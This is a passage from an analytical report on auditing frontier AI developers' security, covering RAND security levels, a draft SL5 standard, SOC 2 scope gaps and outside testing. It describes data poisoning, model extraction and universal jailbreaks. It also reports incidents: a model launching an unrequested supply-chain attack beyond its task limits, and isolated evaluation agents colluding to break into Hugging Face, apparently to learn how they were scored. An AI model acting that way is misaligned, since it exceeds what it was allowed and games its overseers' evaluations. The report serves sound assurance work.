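Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is one in four with two independent layers, one in 16 with four and one in 256 with eight. But if one administrator can switch off all eight layers, an attacker with an even chance of stealing that administrator's password has an even chance of getting past all eight. An ordinary auditor can count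 the layers, but finding out whether they are independent takes someone who knows the system.

The levels give an examiner a good list of questions, but they make poor criteria for a signed conclusion. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An accountant would have trouble with that disagreement, because accountants need criteria that lead competent people to similar measurements. RAND also defines the top level more cautiously, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

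The RAND levels cover only the theft of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still train its next model on data that an attacker had poisoned.

### From RAND's levels to a draft standard

Since 2024, others have turned the top level into something closer to a standard. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March 2026 it published the first draft, version 0.1, of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adds guidance and specific values for AI companies to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Using this catalogue helps auditors, many of whom already know it. But the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, and leaves most other controls to later versions.

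Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's description of the strongest attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with state backing, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. But their draft broadens what a company must protect to include research and software as well as weights, and requires it to guard against sabotage as well as theft.

The draft puts the weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave is supposed to prevent theft even if everything else fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

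Other groups have used the levels as a reference point. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, also from RAND, sketched a scheme for authorising AI developers to serve the federal government and tied its top tier to SL5. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists model weight security among the elements common to 12 companies' policies, so auditors can at least check whether developers keep their own commitments.

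Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which security level frontier developers have reached, but two informed guesses roughly agree. In a talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judges them broadly equivalent to SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* still describes current best practice as short of it. For now, most audits will therefore have to judge how well controls protect against criminals and insiders, although developers are already planning for attacks by states.

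### The skills and where to find them

RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company may have excellent passwords, but a thief could still steal the model's weights from a copy forgotten on an old server. An audit team therefore can't compensate for a missing skill by being very good at the others.

The table adds the threats RAND left out, such as poisoned data and misbehaving AI agents (models that act on their own by running code or using other software). The last column is a rough guide, based partly on where RAND and the task force found their contributors.

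| Skill | Control it lets the team judge | Evidence | Usual source of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access at scale | Limits on which people and programs can read or copy the weights | Account lists, approvals, an inventory of copies | IT audit firms, cloud companies |
| Data-centre and chip security | Isolation of the weights inside chips, racks and buildings | Tests of sample chips, site inspections, measurements of leaking signals | Chip makers, data-centre operators, government laboratories |
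| Insider risk | Vetting, monitoring and two-person rules | Screening files, records of alerts, staged thefts by a trusted employee | Counter-intelligence, corporate investigations |
| Software and data supply chains | Checks on code, equipment and training data before use | Component lists, build records, logs of incoming data | Software security firms, AI data teams |
| Detection of altered or poisoned models | Signing of models, and screening for planted behaviour | Signatures, training records, trials on deliberately poisoned models | AI laboratories, universities |
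| Resistance to model extraction | Limits on what customers can learn about a model by querying it | Query logs across accounts, trial extractions | Machine-learning security researchers |
| Testing of model safeguards | Classifiers and refusal training | Attacks on the version that customers use | AI evaluation firms, independent testers |
| Containment of AI agents | Limits on what agents can run, reach and approve | Permission records, attempts to get out of the test environment | AI laboratories, cloud security teams |
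| Audit method | Whether the evidence supports the company's claim | Complete lists, samples, working papers | Accounting firms, certification bodies |

Identity and access is the skill general auditors are most likely to have. They know how to compare an access list with staff records and check that someone approved each name. They might not ask whether those people need to read the weights. RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't need unrestricted access to the full weights, so a company can require staff to use an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. If 300 people have properly approved access and only 30 need it, an auditor who checks only the approvals will find nothing wrong. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access, though some insisted on the low tens.

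A generalist auditing a data centre may see that the company has turned on "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is working on it, and look no further. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected part of the host computer's processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. An auditor therefore can't tell from the setting alone whether a technician with tools could read the weights. Under the draft standard, companies should test a sample of chips before accepting them, to see whether the host can access the memory and whether the chip rejects unsigned code. A chip specialist can judge whether those tests were adequate.

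An auditor assessing insider risk can easily confirm that a background check took place, but it is harder to say what the check could have found. The routes RAND lists include extortion and placing an agent among the job candidates, and a patient recruit may have a clean record. The draft standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with new checks every 18 months at the lowest and every 13 months at the highest. But it describes private vetting as inherently limited, because a company can use only the sources the law lets it see. The specialist also needs to know how much staff monitoring the law allows, since a control has little value if the company must soon switch it off.

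AI companies have long supply chains. Their codebases can run to billions of lines, according to IFP, a think tank, and RAND's SL3 extends to the suppliers of the air conditioning. A generalist would probably read the main suppliers' contracts and security certificates, but the draft standard also covers the suppliers' own suppliers and those further up the chain. It treats training data as a supply too. All outside data must stay in a separate staging area until the company has screened it, and people review what the screening flags. An ordinary auditor can check whether any data bypassed the staging area. Judging the screening itself takes someone who understands data poisoning, and even that person will often be unsure. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

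A valid signature on a finished model proves that nobody has altered the model since the company signed it. If someone poisoned the training data before then, the signature will still be valid. A specialist would therefore check the training records and try the company's detection method on models that the audit team had deliberately poisoned. This shows whether the method catches known kinds of poisoning, but nobody can yet test a model's behaviour thoroughly enough to rule out other kinds.

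Most access controls stop people who have no permission, but in model extraction the attacker may be a paying customer who sends many queries and uses the answers to work out the weights or train an imitation. RAND's protections include a cap on queries from the same credentials at SL3 and a constant response time at SL5. An auditor who tests the cap on one account could easily miss an attacker who spreads the queries across 500 accounts. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, so a specialist who sounds certain about it should have to explain why.

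Testing a model's safeguards takes people skilled at attacking them, and the team must also make sure the test is fair. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to put safeguards under strong pressure and to verify that the system they test is the one in use. They also want developers to promise not to train on the auditors' test questions. A generalist reading a good test report might not notice that it covers last month's version, or that the model had been trained on the questions.

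An auditor may mistake AI agents for ordinary automated accounts, which do the same few things every day. Agents can improvise, and may do harm by combining permissions that are harmless separately. For example, an agent with permission to read a file and send messages can send the file out. The specialist therefore tests combinations of permissions. The draft standard lets AI models run their own research experiments only in confined environments outside the enclaves. It counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider, although version 0.1 contains no measures aimed specifically at one.

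Security specialists are likely to have gaps in their knowledge of audit method. A skilled tester may spend two weeks breaking into one group of computers without asking whether the company's list of computers is complete. She may also report on the system as it was on a single day, when the claim covers six months. Brundage and colleagues suggest different schedules for different controls. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, look again after a release or an incident, and monitor settings continuously. Someone has to combine these results into one conclusion about one period, and accountants have the most practice at that.

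### State attackers and security clearance

RAND found eight attack routes that were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Someone who has spent a career defending banks against criminals may never have encountered any of them. According to RAND, even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools, or assume they can't work.

The public record of attacks doesn't help an audit team much. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the strongest state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Six months of clean logs are therefore poor evidence that no state took the weights, though they are fairly good evidence against theft by a clumsy employee.

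Not every auditor needs a security clearance. The draft standard is public, and anyone competent can check whether a door needs two people to open it or how fast data can leave an enclave. RAND asks for protection at SL5 equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets, but a company can build to that level without holding any such secrets. An uncleared team could conclude that a developer built what the draft requires, but it would be much less able to judge whether the result would stop an attack by a state, because the best information about what states can do is classified.

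Governments are the main source of that information, and of people who have used it. RAND expected that reaching SL5, the top security level, would probably require help from the national security community, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Mitch and colleagues propose that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lend testers to AI companies, that existing government programmes help vet the companies' staff, and that officials find quicker ways to share classified intelligence. Under the strictest of their schemes, the government would also run penetration tests itself. Government assessors already examine the most sensitive defence suppliers under the Pentagon's CMMC scheme.

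The government could also do the whole job. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, observes that the framework assumes a private market of assessors that doesn't yet exist. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. That seems right for SL4 and SL5, where most of the necessary knowledge is already in government. It is less convincing for model safeguards, because Mitch and colleagues warn that the government may lack the technical expertise to keep up with AI.

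American officials test models but not the security controls that protect them. By May 2026, every major American frontier developer had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, and the centre had completed over 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

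Secrecy also creates a problem for assurance. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that uses a classified benchmark to measure models' cyber capability, and Semafor reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish details of its framework for evaluating cyber risks. If the government tested companies' defences the same way, the results could be very useful to the companies and to officials, but an examiner could hardly use them in a report to a bank, because assurance standards require the intended users to have access to the criteria. A cleared specialist might also find a serious flaw and be forbidden to explain it to the partner who signs the report. The partner would then need a clearance too, or have to sign without understanding the most important finding.

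High security also makes auditing harder. Under the draft standard, a visitor without the company's own top vetting level must have an escort at all times in the most protected areas, and the escort will often be a colleague of the people under audit. All code must be tested and signed before it runs in an enclave, so testers can't write and run code freely, and the company will see their tools before they use them. The draft also lets the company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredit the facility, so an outside auditor should treat that accreditation as the company's own claim. These rules make sense for security, but the auditor should negotiate exceptions and extra safeguards before the work starts.

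### Consortia and subcontractors

Hardly any firm can have all nine skills, and Brundage and colleagues expect such gaps to remain common for some time. They want frontier auditors to have, at a minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. When one organisation lacks this range, they recommend that a large professional services firm hire AI specialists as subcontractors or that several organisations form a consortium. Subcontractors would work under "flow-down" agreements, which pass the firm's obligations on to them. In either arrangement, a lead auditor coordinates the work and, like an examiner who uses specialists, is responsible for all of it.

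The strongest reason to combine firms is that very few could bid if the law or the market required one firm to have every skill, and those few would have to recruit from the same small group of people. Combining firms lets penetration testers, who already have an established trade, keep doing what they are good at. It also makes room for people who couldn't lead an audit. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left an AI company might work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, instead of being kept out by a long ban.

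When several organisations share an audit, they can miss a risk that falls outside each one's part of the work. Suppose an accounting firm leads an audit, a security firm tests the network and a research group tests the model. A supplier delivers training data every week over an approved connection. The security firm finds no way to break into the connection, the research group finds nothing odd in the model's behaviour, and the accountants confirm that the supplier signed the right contract. All three reports are accurate, but nobody has asked whether the supplier could send poisoned data. Brundage and colleagues worry about this gap between traditional security and AI-specific risks such as poisoning. They say the lead auditor must see the security firm's findings even when the developer hired that firm separately.

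The lead auditor could reduce the risk by listing RAND's nine categories of attack, plus poisoning, safeguards and agents, and naming one responsible firm for each of the 12. A second list could name who checks each point where data or permissions pass from one firm's area to another's. The lists would take almost no effort to make, and anything left unassigned would be easy to see.

Diluted responsibility is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might be a "front" while a subcontractor does all the work. But they argue that this could happen under any rules, and point to evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. Signing gives the lead a reason to ask questions, but the lead also needs the knowledge to ask good ones, so at least one senior person on its own staff should be able to challenge the specialists'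 conclusions.

Confidentiality could make this worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer might show its most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict agreement. That protects secrets, but if the lead is excluded, he signs for evidence he has never seen. The lead should be among those given access, even if that means fewer specialists are.

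Every extra firm is also another place where an attacker could steal a description of the developer's defences. RAND counts vendors with access to information among its 38 attack routes. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given to an outside contractor. The newsletter doesn't describe the contractor as an auditor, but an auditor's access could be exploited in the same way.

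### How far a control catalogue can help

A generalist who can't hire all these people might hope for good instructions instead. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes an AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems, with guidelines on how to audit them. The edition for companies that develop and train models, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, was released on 22 June 2026.

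Any trained auditor could follow many of the steps in such an audit. To examine secure development, the auditor first interviews the people in charge and reads the policies. The auditor then gets a complete inventory of the models built or changed during the audit period and compares it with the logs of training runs, the code repositories and the systems that release models to customers. For each model in a sample, the auditor looks for records such as a threat model, test reports and evidence of repairs. The auditor also checks that the company signs the weights and validates them before use.

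The comparison with the training logs is especially useful because an accountant would know that he needs a complete list, but might not know that a model missing from the company's register could still appear in the log of training runs. The guidelines also tell auditors to obtain any SOC 2 or ISO reports and check that these cover the training environment and data pipelines. An inattentive reader might only note that a certificate exists.

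Other steps require expertise that the generalist lacks. One is for the auditor to ensure that the company tests its models against extraction, poisoning and other attacks, and that the findings are "properly mitigated". A generalist can confirm that a test report exists and that someone marked each finding as closed, but can't judge whether the testers were competent or whether the repairs work. Another step is to ensure adequate coverage of attacks through prompts, including attacks in several languages and through images. For AI agents, the auditor should also evaluate the model's internal safety mechanisms, such as its refusals. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to apply professional judgement and keep up with current practice, which is reasonable advice for those who already know the field.

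The SL5 draft has the same weakness in a different form. It leaves each company to set its own thresholds for screening data for poisoning, because nobody knows what the right ones are. For buildings and equipment, it gives exact values, so two competent inspectors should get much the same answers. Racks that hold the weights must weaken leaking signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, and guards must answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores the material.

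An examiner can still use a catalogue to plan the team. Before accepting an engagement, he could mark every step in it that depends on a word such as "adequate" or "properly". If he can't say what would count as inadequate, he needs a specialist for that step.

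## What do today's audits and outside reviews of AI companies examine?

The client usually decides which systems an examiner's team will see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each hold a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI. On their trust and compliance pages, they describe the scope of these audits mostly as a list of products. They don't state there whether the auditors examined the chip clusters used to train the models, every stored copy of the weights, or how well the safeguards resist an attacker.

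Government testers and research groups examine the models more directly than auditors do, but they don't sign assurance reports. A customer who wants to know whether a developer is secure therefore has to combine two kinds of evidence about different things.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold

| Company | Document | Scope, as the company describes it | Period or date | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
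| OpenAI | SOC 2 type 2 | The API and ChatGPT business products | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Not named |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | The API and several ChatGPT business products | Not given | Not named |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models | Not given | Not named |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 types 1 and 2 | Commercial products | Not given | Not named |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | Commercial products | Not given | Not named |
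| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Its AI management system | Announced January 2025 | Schellman Compliance |
| Google | SOC 2 and SOC 3 | A long list of services, including the Gemini app | Twelve months, renewed every quarter | Ernst & Young LLP and Coalfire are its auditors |
| Google | ISO/IEC 27001 | A long list of services, including the Gemini app | May 2024 to May 2027 | EY CertifyPoint |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app | Announced December 2024 | Not named |

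OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 report on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The report omits the fifth category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately and would be hard to claim for a language model. Together with the previous report, which covered January to June 2025, it covers 18 months without a gap. OpenAI states on the portal that an independent auditor did the work but doesn't name the firm there, and customers have to log in to read the report.

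OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, including the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) and Codex, its coding assistant. The list doesn't include the consumer version of ChatGPT. Six of the eight products are covered by SOC 2 and both of the ISO standards on the list. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* includes only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu in the scope of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A customer who needs the certificate to cover Codex would need to check the certificate itself. *Security & privacy* also says that a Cloud Security Alliance registry has "evaluated" OpenAI's business products, but the badge for that registry is labeled "Self-Assessment".

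Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports with its ISO certificates and refers customers to its trust portal for copies, but doesn't state the period they cover or name the auditor. It gave more detail when it announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, naming the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredits Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that the company has an entry for the standard, but doesn't show the scope or the certifier.

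Google is the most open of the three. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* names the company's auditors and describes a report that anyone may read, with the same scope as the SOC 2 report but less detail. Google renews its main reports four times a year. Each covers the previous twelve months and comes out two or three months after the period ends. Frequent renewal matters because AI changes fast. If OpenAI keeps to a yearly cycle, a customer who reads its report in May 2027 will be relying on evidence from a period that ended almost eleven months earlier.

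The early ISO/IEC 42001 certificates deserve some caution. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certificate in December 2024, and Anthropic's followed a month later. Both predate ISO/IEC 42006, so the certifiers had to decide for themselves what their auditors needed to know about AI, and outsiders can't check whether they decided well.

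### Weights, training clusters and safeguards

The machines that serve a model to customers must hold a copy of its weights, so an audit covering twelve months of OpenAI's API probably tested some controls that protect that copy, such as limits on who can administer the machines. But developers also tend to keep weights in the cluster that trained the model, in researchers' storage and in backups, and a thief needs only one copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say on their compliance pages whether their SOC 2 audits covered these other copies.

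The best public clue to what Anthropic's audit covered comes from Carahsoft, a reseller to governments. Its *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a document about a Texas programme for cloud services, describes the API as running within a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is normally the set of machines that serve customers, so the phrase suggests, but doesn't prove, that the audit excluded Anthropic's research systems.

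OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is unusual because its scope includes "models" as well as products. But the standard concerns management and, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Certifiers also acknowledge the limits of their certificates. EY CertifyPoint (2026) warns that Google's quality management certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, because certification based on samples has limits. The same limits apply to security certificates. Google's ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, which EY CertifyPoint (2025) refers to in a related certificate for health data, runs for three years.

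Safeguards are even harder to find in the public scope. Google Cloud (2026) includes Model Armor, which screens a language model's inputs and outputs, in its July 2026 list of audited services. Google's SOC reports, ISO certificates, payment-card certification and penetration testing all cover it, which is a good sign for the servers and accounts behind it. However, the list doesn't show whether the auditors tested only who may change Model Armor's settings, or also how often a skilled attacker gets a dangerous request through.

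The same list shows that coverage can vary between services that sound alike. The penetration testing report covers the Gemini app, but the list does not mark "Generative AI on Vertex AI", through which business customers use Google's models, as covered. That service may have had other tests, but Google does not claim in this list that all its AI services have passed a penetration test.

### How a clean SOC 2 report can leave them out

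Suppose a developer trains its models in one data centre, lets researchers keep copies in a second, and serves customers from a third. For its SOC 2 report, the developer defines the system as the customer service in the third data centre. It has promised customers to keep their data confidential and the service available, so it chooses controls that serve those promises. The accountant tests the controls for a year, finds no exceptions and gives a clean opinion.

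In the fifth month, someone copies the weights from the researchers' storage. The accountant's opinion is still correct because the theft happened outside the system that the company described, and the company hadn't promised its customers anything about the weights. This can happen even when nobody hides anything from the accountant.

The accountant has some power over the description because the description must meet its own set of criteria. The AICPA proposed updating those criteria in November 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A useful change would be to make AI companies state which copies of their weights lie outside the system. Readers would then know about the gap before they relied on the report, though disclosure wouldn't protect the copies.

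The controls have to meet the Trust Services Criteria, the AICPA's benchmarks for SOC 2. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a good control might have. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. This makes sense for a small firm that doesn't need everything a large one needs. But it also means that even if the AICPA added a point of focus about protecting model weights, a developer could still earn a clean report without a control for it.

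### The dispute over AI in the criteria

The current criteria fall into the same five categories for every kind of company, and AI isn't one of them. Accountants mostly argue that the criteria are already general enough to cover AI. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, points out that they rest on the COSO framework, a widely used model of internal control that begins with a company's leadership and its assessment of risk. The firm argues that companies can address the risks of AI within this framework.

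General security criteria can cover AI risks that they don't name. A company that assesses its risks honestly should notice that someone might steal its model weights, and a criterion that requires it to restrict access to valuable information applies to those weights as well as to a customer database. An auditor doesn't need a new criterion to ask why 300 people can read the weights file. General criteria also stay relevant longer. A list of AI attacks written in 2023 would have included little about agents that run their own code.

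*A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article by an AICPA writer, makes the broader case for having accountants evaluate AI. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA argues that all assurance work shares a rigorous process, which accountants can apply to many subjects. Richard Jackson of EY adds that SOC reports already cover how a company governs its technology development and whether the developers are competent. He wants auditors to work alongside IT professionals in what he calls a "two-in-the-box mentality". Kostelec expects audits of how well an AI system functions to take place mainly at the companies that develop it, and audits of governance at the companies that use it.

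But the article also acknowledges that no comprehensive framework exists for AI. Danielle Supkis Cheek, of the software company Caseware, describes a "scope negotiation" before the work begins, in which the vendor considers its risks and what it is trying to guard against. This later helps determine the criteria. A developer that worries mainly about biased answers could end up with a good report on bias that doesn't cover theft. The accountants are right that the existing criteria can cover weights and safeguards, but any particular report may not cover them, because the criteria are general and require an examiner to look at very little that is specific to AI.

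In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments close on 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In a webcast announcement, *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG said it expected the revision to include "new or enhanced considerations" for AI. It also listed the engagement team's competence among the questions that AI raises for a SOC report. Examiners will keep using the current criteria until the AICPA adopts a revision.

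A company that doesn't want to wait can add to its SOC 2 report. Schellman, which issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, offers a "SOC 2+" report in which the auditor also tests the 38 controls in an annex to that standard. Schellman sells both kinds of report and recommends the expanded one for AI-specific risks that a company's current SOC 2 categories don't include. Its examples are assessing the impact of AI systems, managing their data and using them responsibly. From these, a bank would learn more about how a developer runs its AI than about whether someone could steal the model's weights.

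Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a certification for AI systems and agents, separate from SOC 2. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of such systems. Their decision to create a separate product suggests that SOC 2 reports did not fully meet that need. But business risk mostly concerns what an AI system might do to the company that uses it, so a developer's training cluster may well lie outside this review too.

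EY argues in *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* that AI can now combine several minor weaknesses into a complete break-in within minutes or hours. A company that ranks each weakness separately by severity might leave all of them for later. EY therefore doubts that it is still enough for a SOC report to state that the company performs an annual penetration test and fixes what the testers find. It wants companies to repair critical flaws in days instead of weeks or months, test newly changed systems before using them, and examine the makers of their ticketing and access-management software as closely as they examine their cloud providers.

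EY would earn more from longer audits, so it isn't neutral. But its advice fits AI developers well, because someone who can change the software that builds and releases a model may not need to break into the data centre. EY's proposals would make a SOC report much better evidence about the systems in its scope, but they wouldn't widen that scope.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and their safeguards, often before release. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it is supposed to refuse. In December 2025, the institute reported finding one in every system it had tested. But the time needed had grown. For safeguards against biological misuse, its experts took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

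SOC 2 reports seldom contain this kind of evidence. It shows that the safeguards had improved a lot but that skilled people could still defeat them. However, nobody has agreed how many hours a safeguard should withstand attack. One that lasts seven hours might stop a casual attacker but barely delay a determined group.

The institute also measures what models can do in cyberattacks. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside the limits of its task. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

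Turning off the classifiers was the right way to measure what the model would do by itself, but a customer can't learn from the result whether the classifiers would have stopped the attack. A developer could fairly answer that nobody outside the company can use the model without them. An auditor would then want to know who inside the company can, and what limits them. That is a question about access controls, which an accountant is well able to investigate.

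### METR

METR, a research nonprofit, reviews AI developers' own reports on risk. In 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

An outside review of a company's risk report resembles an assurance engagement in that an outsider checks a claim the company has made about itself. But an examiner tests whether the evidence is complete and whether the controls ran as the company described, while a reviewer of a risk report mainly judges whether the argument is sound, starting with the evidence the company chose to present. A sound argument can rest on a false statement about how well the company monitors its models, and finding that out requires checking logs and samples patiently, as an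 auditor does.

METR has also investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR published a brief independent investigation in August, which aimed to understand how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

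An accountant could have established that the isolation failed, when it failed and who was supposed to notice. To work out why the agents attacked, METR needed people who could read a model's reasoning and judge how far to trust it. Knowing why they attacked is valuable for designing better containment. But METR did the work quickly, after the event, and on a single episode, so its findings don't establish whether OpenAI's containment worked over a period of time.

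The incident also illustrates how little a product-based audit may reveal about a developer. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report ended on 30 June, so it couldn't have covered July. A report that did cover July would still have been limited to the products on OpenAI's list, and the attack began in an internal evaluation, which isn't one of them. Brundage and colleagues warned in January 2026 that models can cause harm even if a company never releases them. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because an auditor who studies only one part may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

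### Commercial testers and bug bounties

AI companies also pay outsiders to attack their systems. Google's compliance programme includes a penetration testing report, with a list of the services the report covers. OpenAI runs a public bug bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with independent security researchers. OpenAI pays according to the severity of each flaw and promises legal protection for testing in good faith. Anthropic's private bounties, run through a similar company called HackerOne, cover weaknesses in its models as well as ordinary security flaws.

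Bug bounties last much longer than a penetration test and attract people whom audit firms would not think to hire. Each valid report is strong evidence that a particular flaw existed. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because the company might be secure, the reward might be too small, or the best researchers might have been working on another company's software. Participants also usually start with whatever an outsider can reach, so they are unlikely to test whether an engineer inside the company could copy the model's weights.

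A penetration test at least has an agreed scope and a fixed team, so anyone who reads the full report can judge how hard the testers tried. Most customers see only a tick in a table, so they know that a test took place but not what the testers found.

### What outside readers can rely on

SOC 2 reports follow a published standard, and the accountants who sign them can lose their licences. A bank that receives one knows roughly what "effective in all material respects" means, whichever firm signed. It can compare two developers' reports, complain to a state board if the work was careless, and perhaps sue. These protections are valuable, but they cover only the accountant's conclusion about the system the company described, even if the bank wanted to know about something else.

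The specialists examine the model in more depth but have far fewer obligations to the bank. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share confidential information with outside assessors can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Readers therefore often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. A government institute has less reason to please a developer than a contractor does, but it still needs developers to let it test their models before release.

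Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second level, which gives reviewers more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company says. Some of them are from METR and AIUC, which would probably be hired for some of these reviews, so they have an interest similar to that of accounting firms that recommend longer SOC reports. Their description of today's access is still credible, particularly since it reflects poorly on the reviews that some of them perform.

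An accountant could combine the two kinds of evidence by hiring a specialist to attack the safeguards as part of a SOC 2 examination. Some may already do this, but American rules bar them from mentioning the specialist's work in a clean opinion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say on their compliance pages whether their examiners used a specialist.

For now, a customer with access to the full report should read the description of the system before the opinion. If the description doesn't mention the training cluster or the researchers' storage, the customer can ask the developer when the controls there were tested, and by whom. The customer can ask the same about safeguards, and should also ask which version of the model the testers attacked. A developer may have good reasons not to publish the answers, but a large customer with a confidentiality agreement is in a strong position to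 insist on them.

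## How can controls be assessed when the model itself is poorly understood?

An auditor can assess many of a developer's security controls without understanding how the model works, for example by checking whether two people approved every copy of the weights. Other controls change what the model does, and an auditor can judge those only by testing the model or looking inside it. Both methods give far less certainty than reading an access rule, because nobody, including the developer, can predict from the weights how a model will respond to every request.

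### Controls around the model and controls that work through it

| Control | What an auditor can establish without understanding any model | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals for each copy of the weights | Whether the rule covers every known route, and whether staff followed it | Routes that nobody has thought of |
| A physical limit on how fast data can leave | The speed, by measuring it | Very little |
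| Restrictions on an AI agent's account | Which files and services the account can open | Harm from combining permitted actions |
| A classifier that screens requests | Whether it was on for all traffic, and who could change it | Which harmful requests it misses |
| Refusal training | Whether the company did the training, and on which version | Which harmful requests the model still answers |
| Screening a new model for planted behaviour | Whether the company ran the screening before release | What the screening missed |

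Approvals, speed limits and account restrictions operate outside the model, while refusal training works entirely through the model's behaviour. Classifiers fall in between because they run as separate programs but are themselves trained models. If a developer puts a classifier in front of a poorly understood model, the auditor has two models to test.

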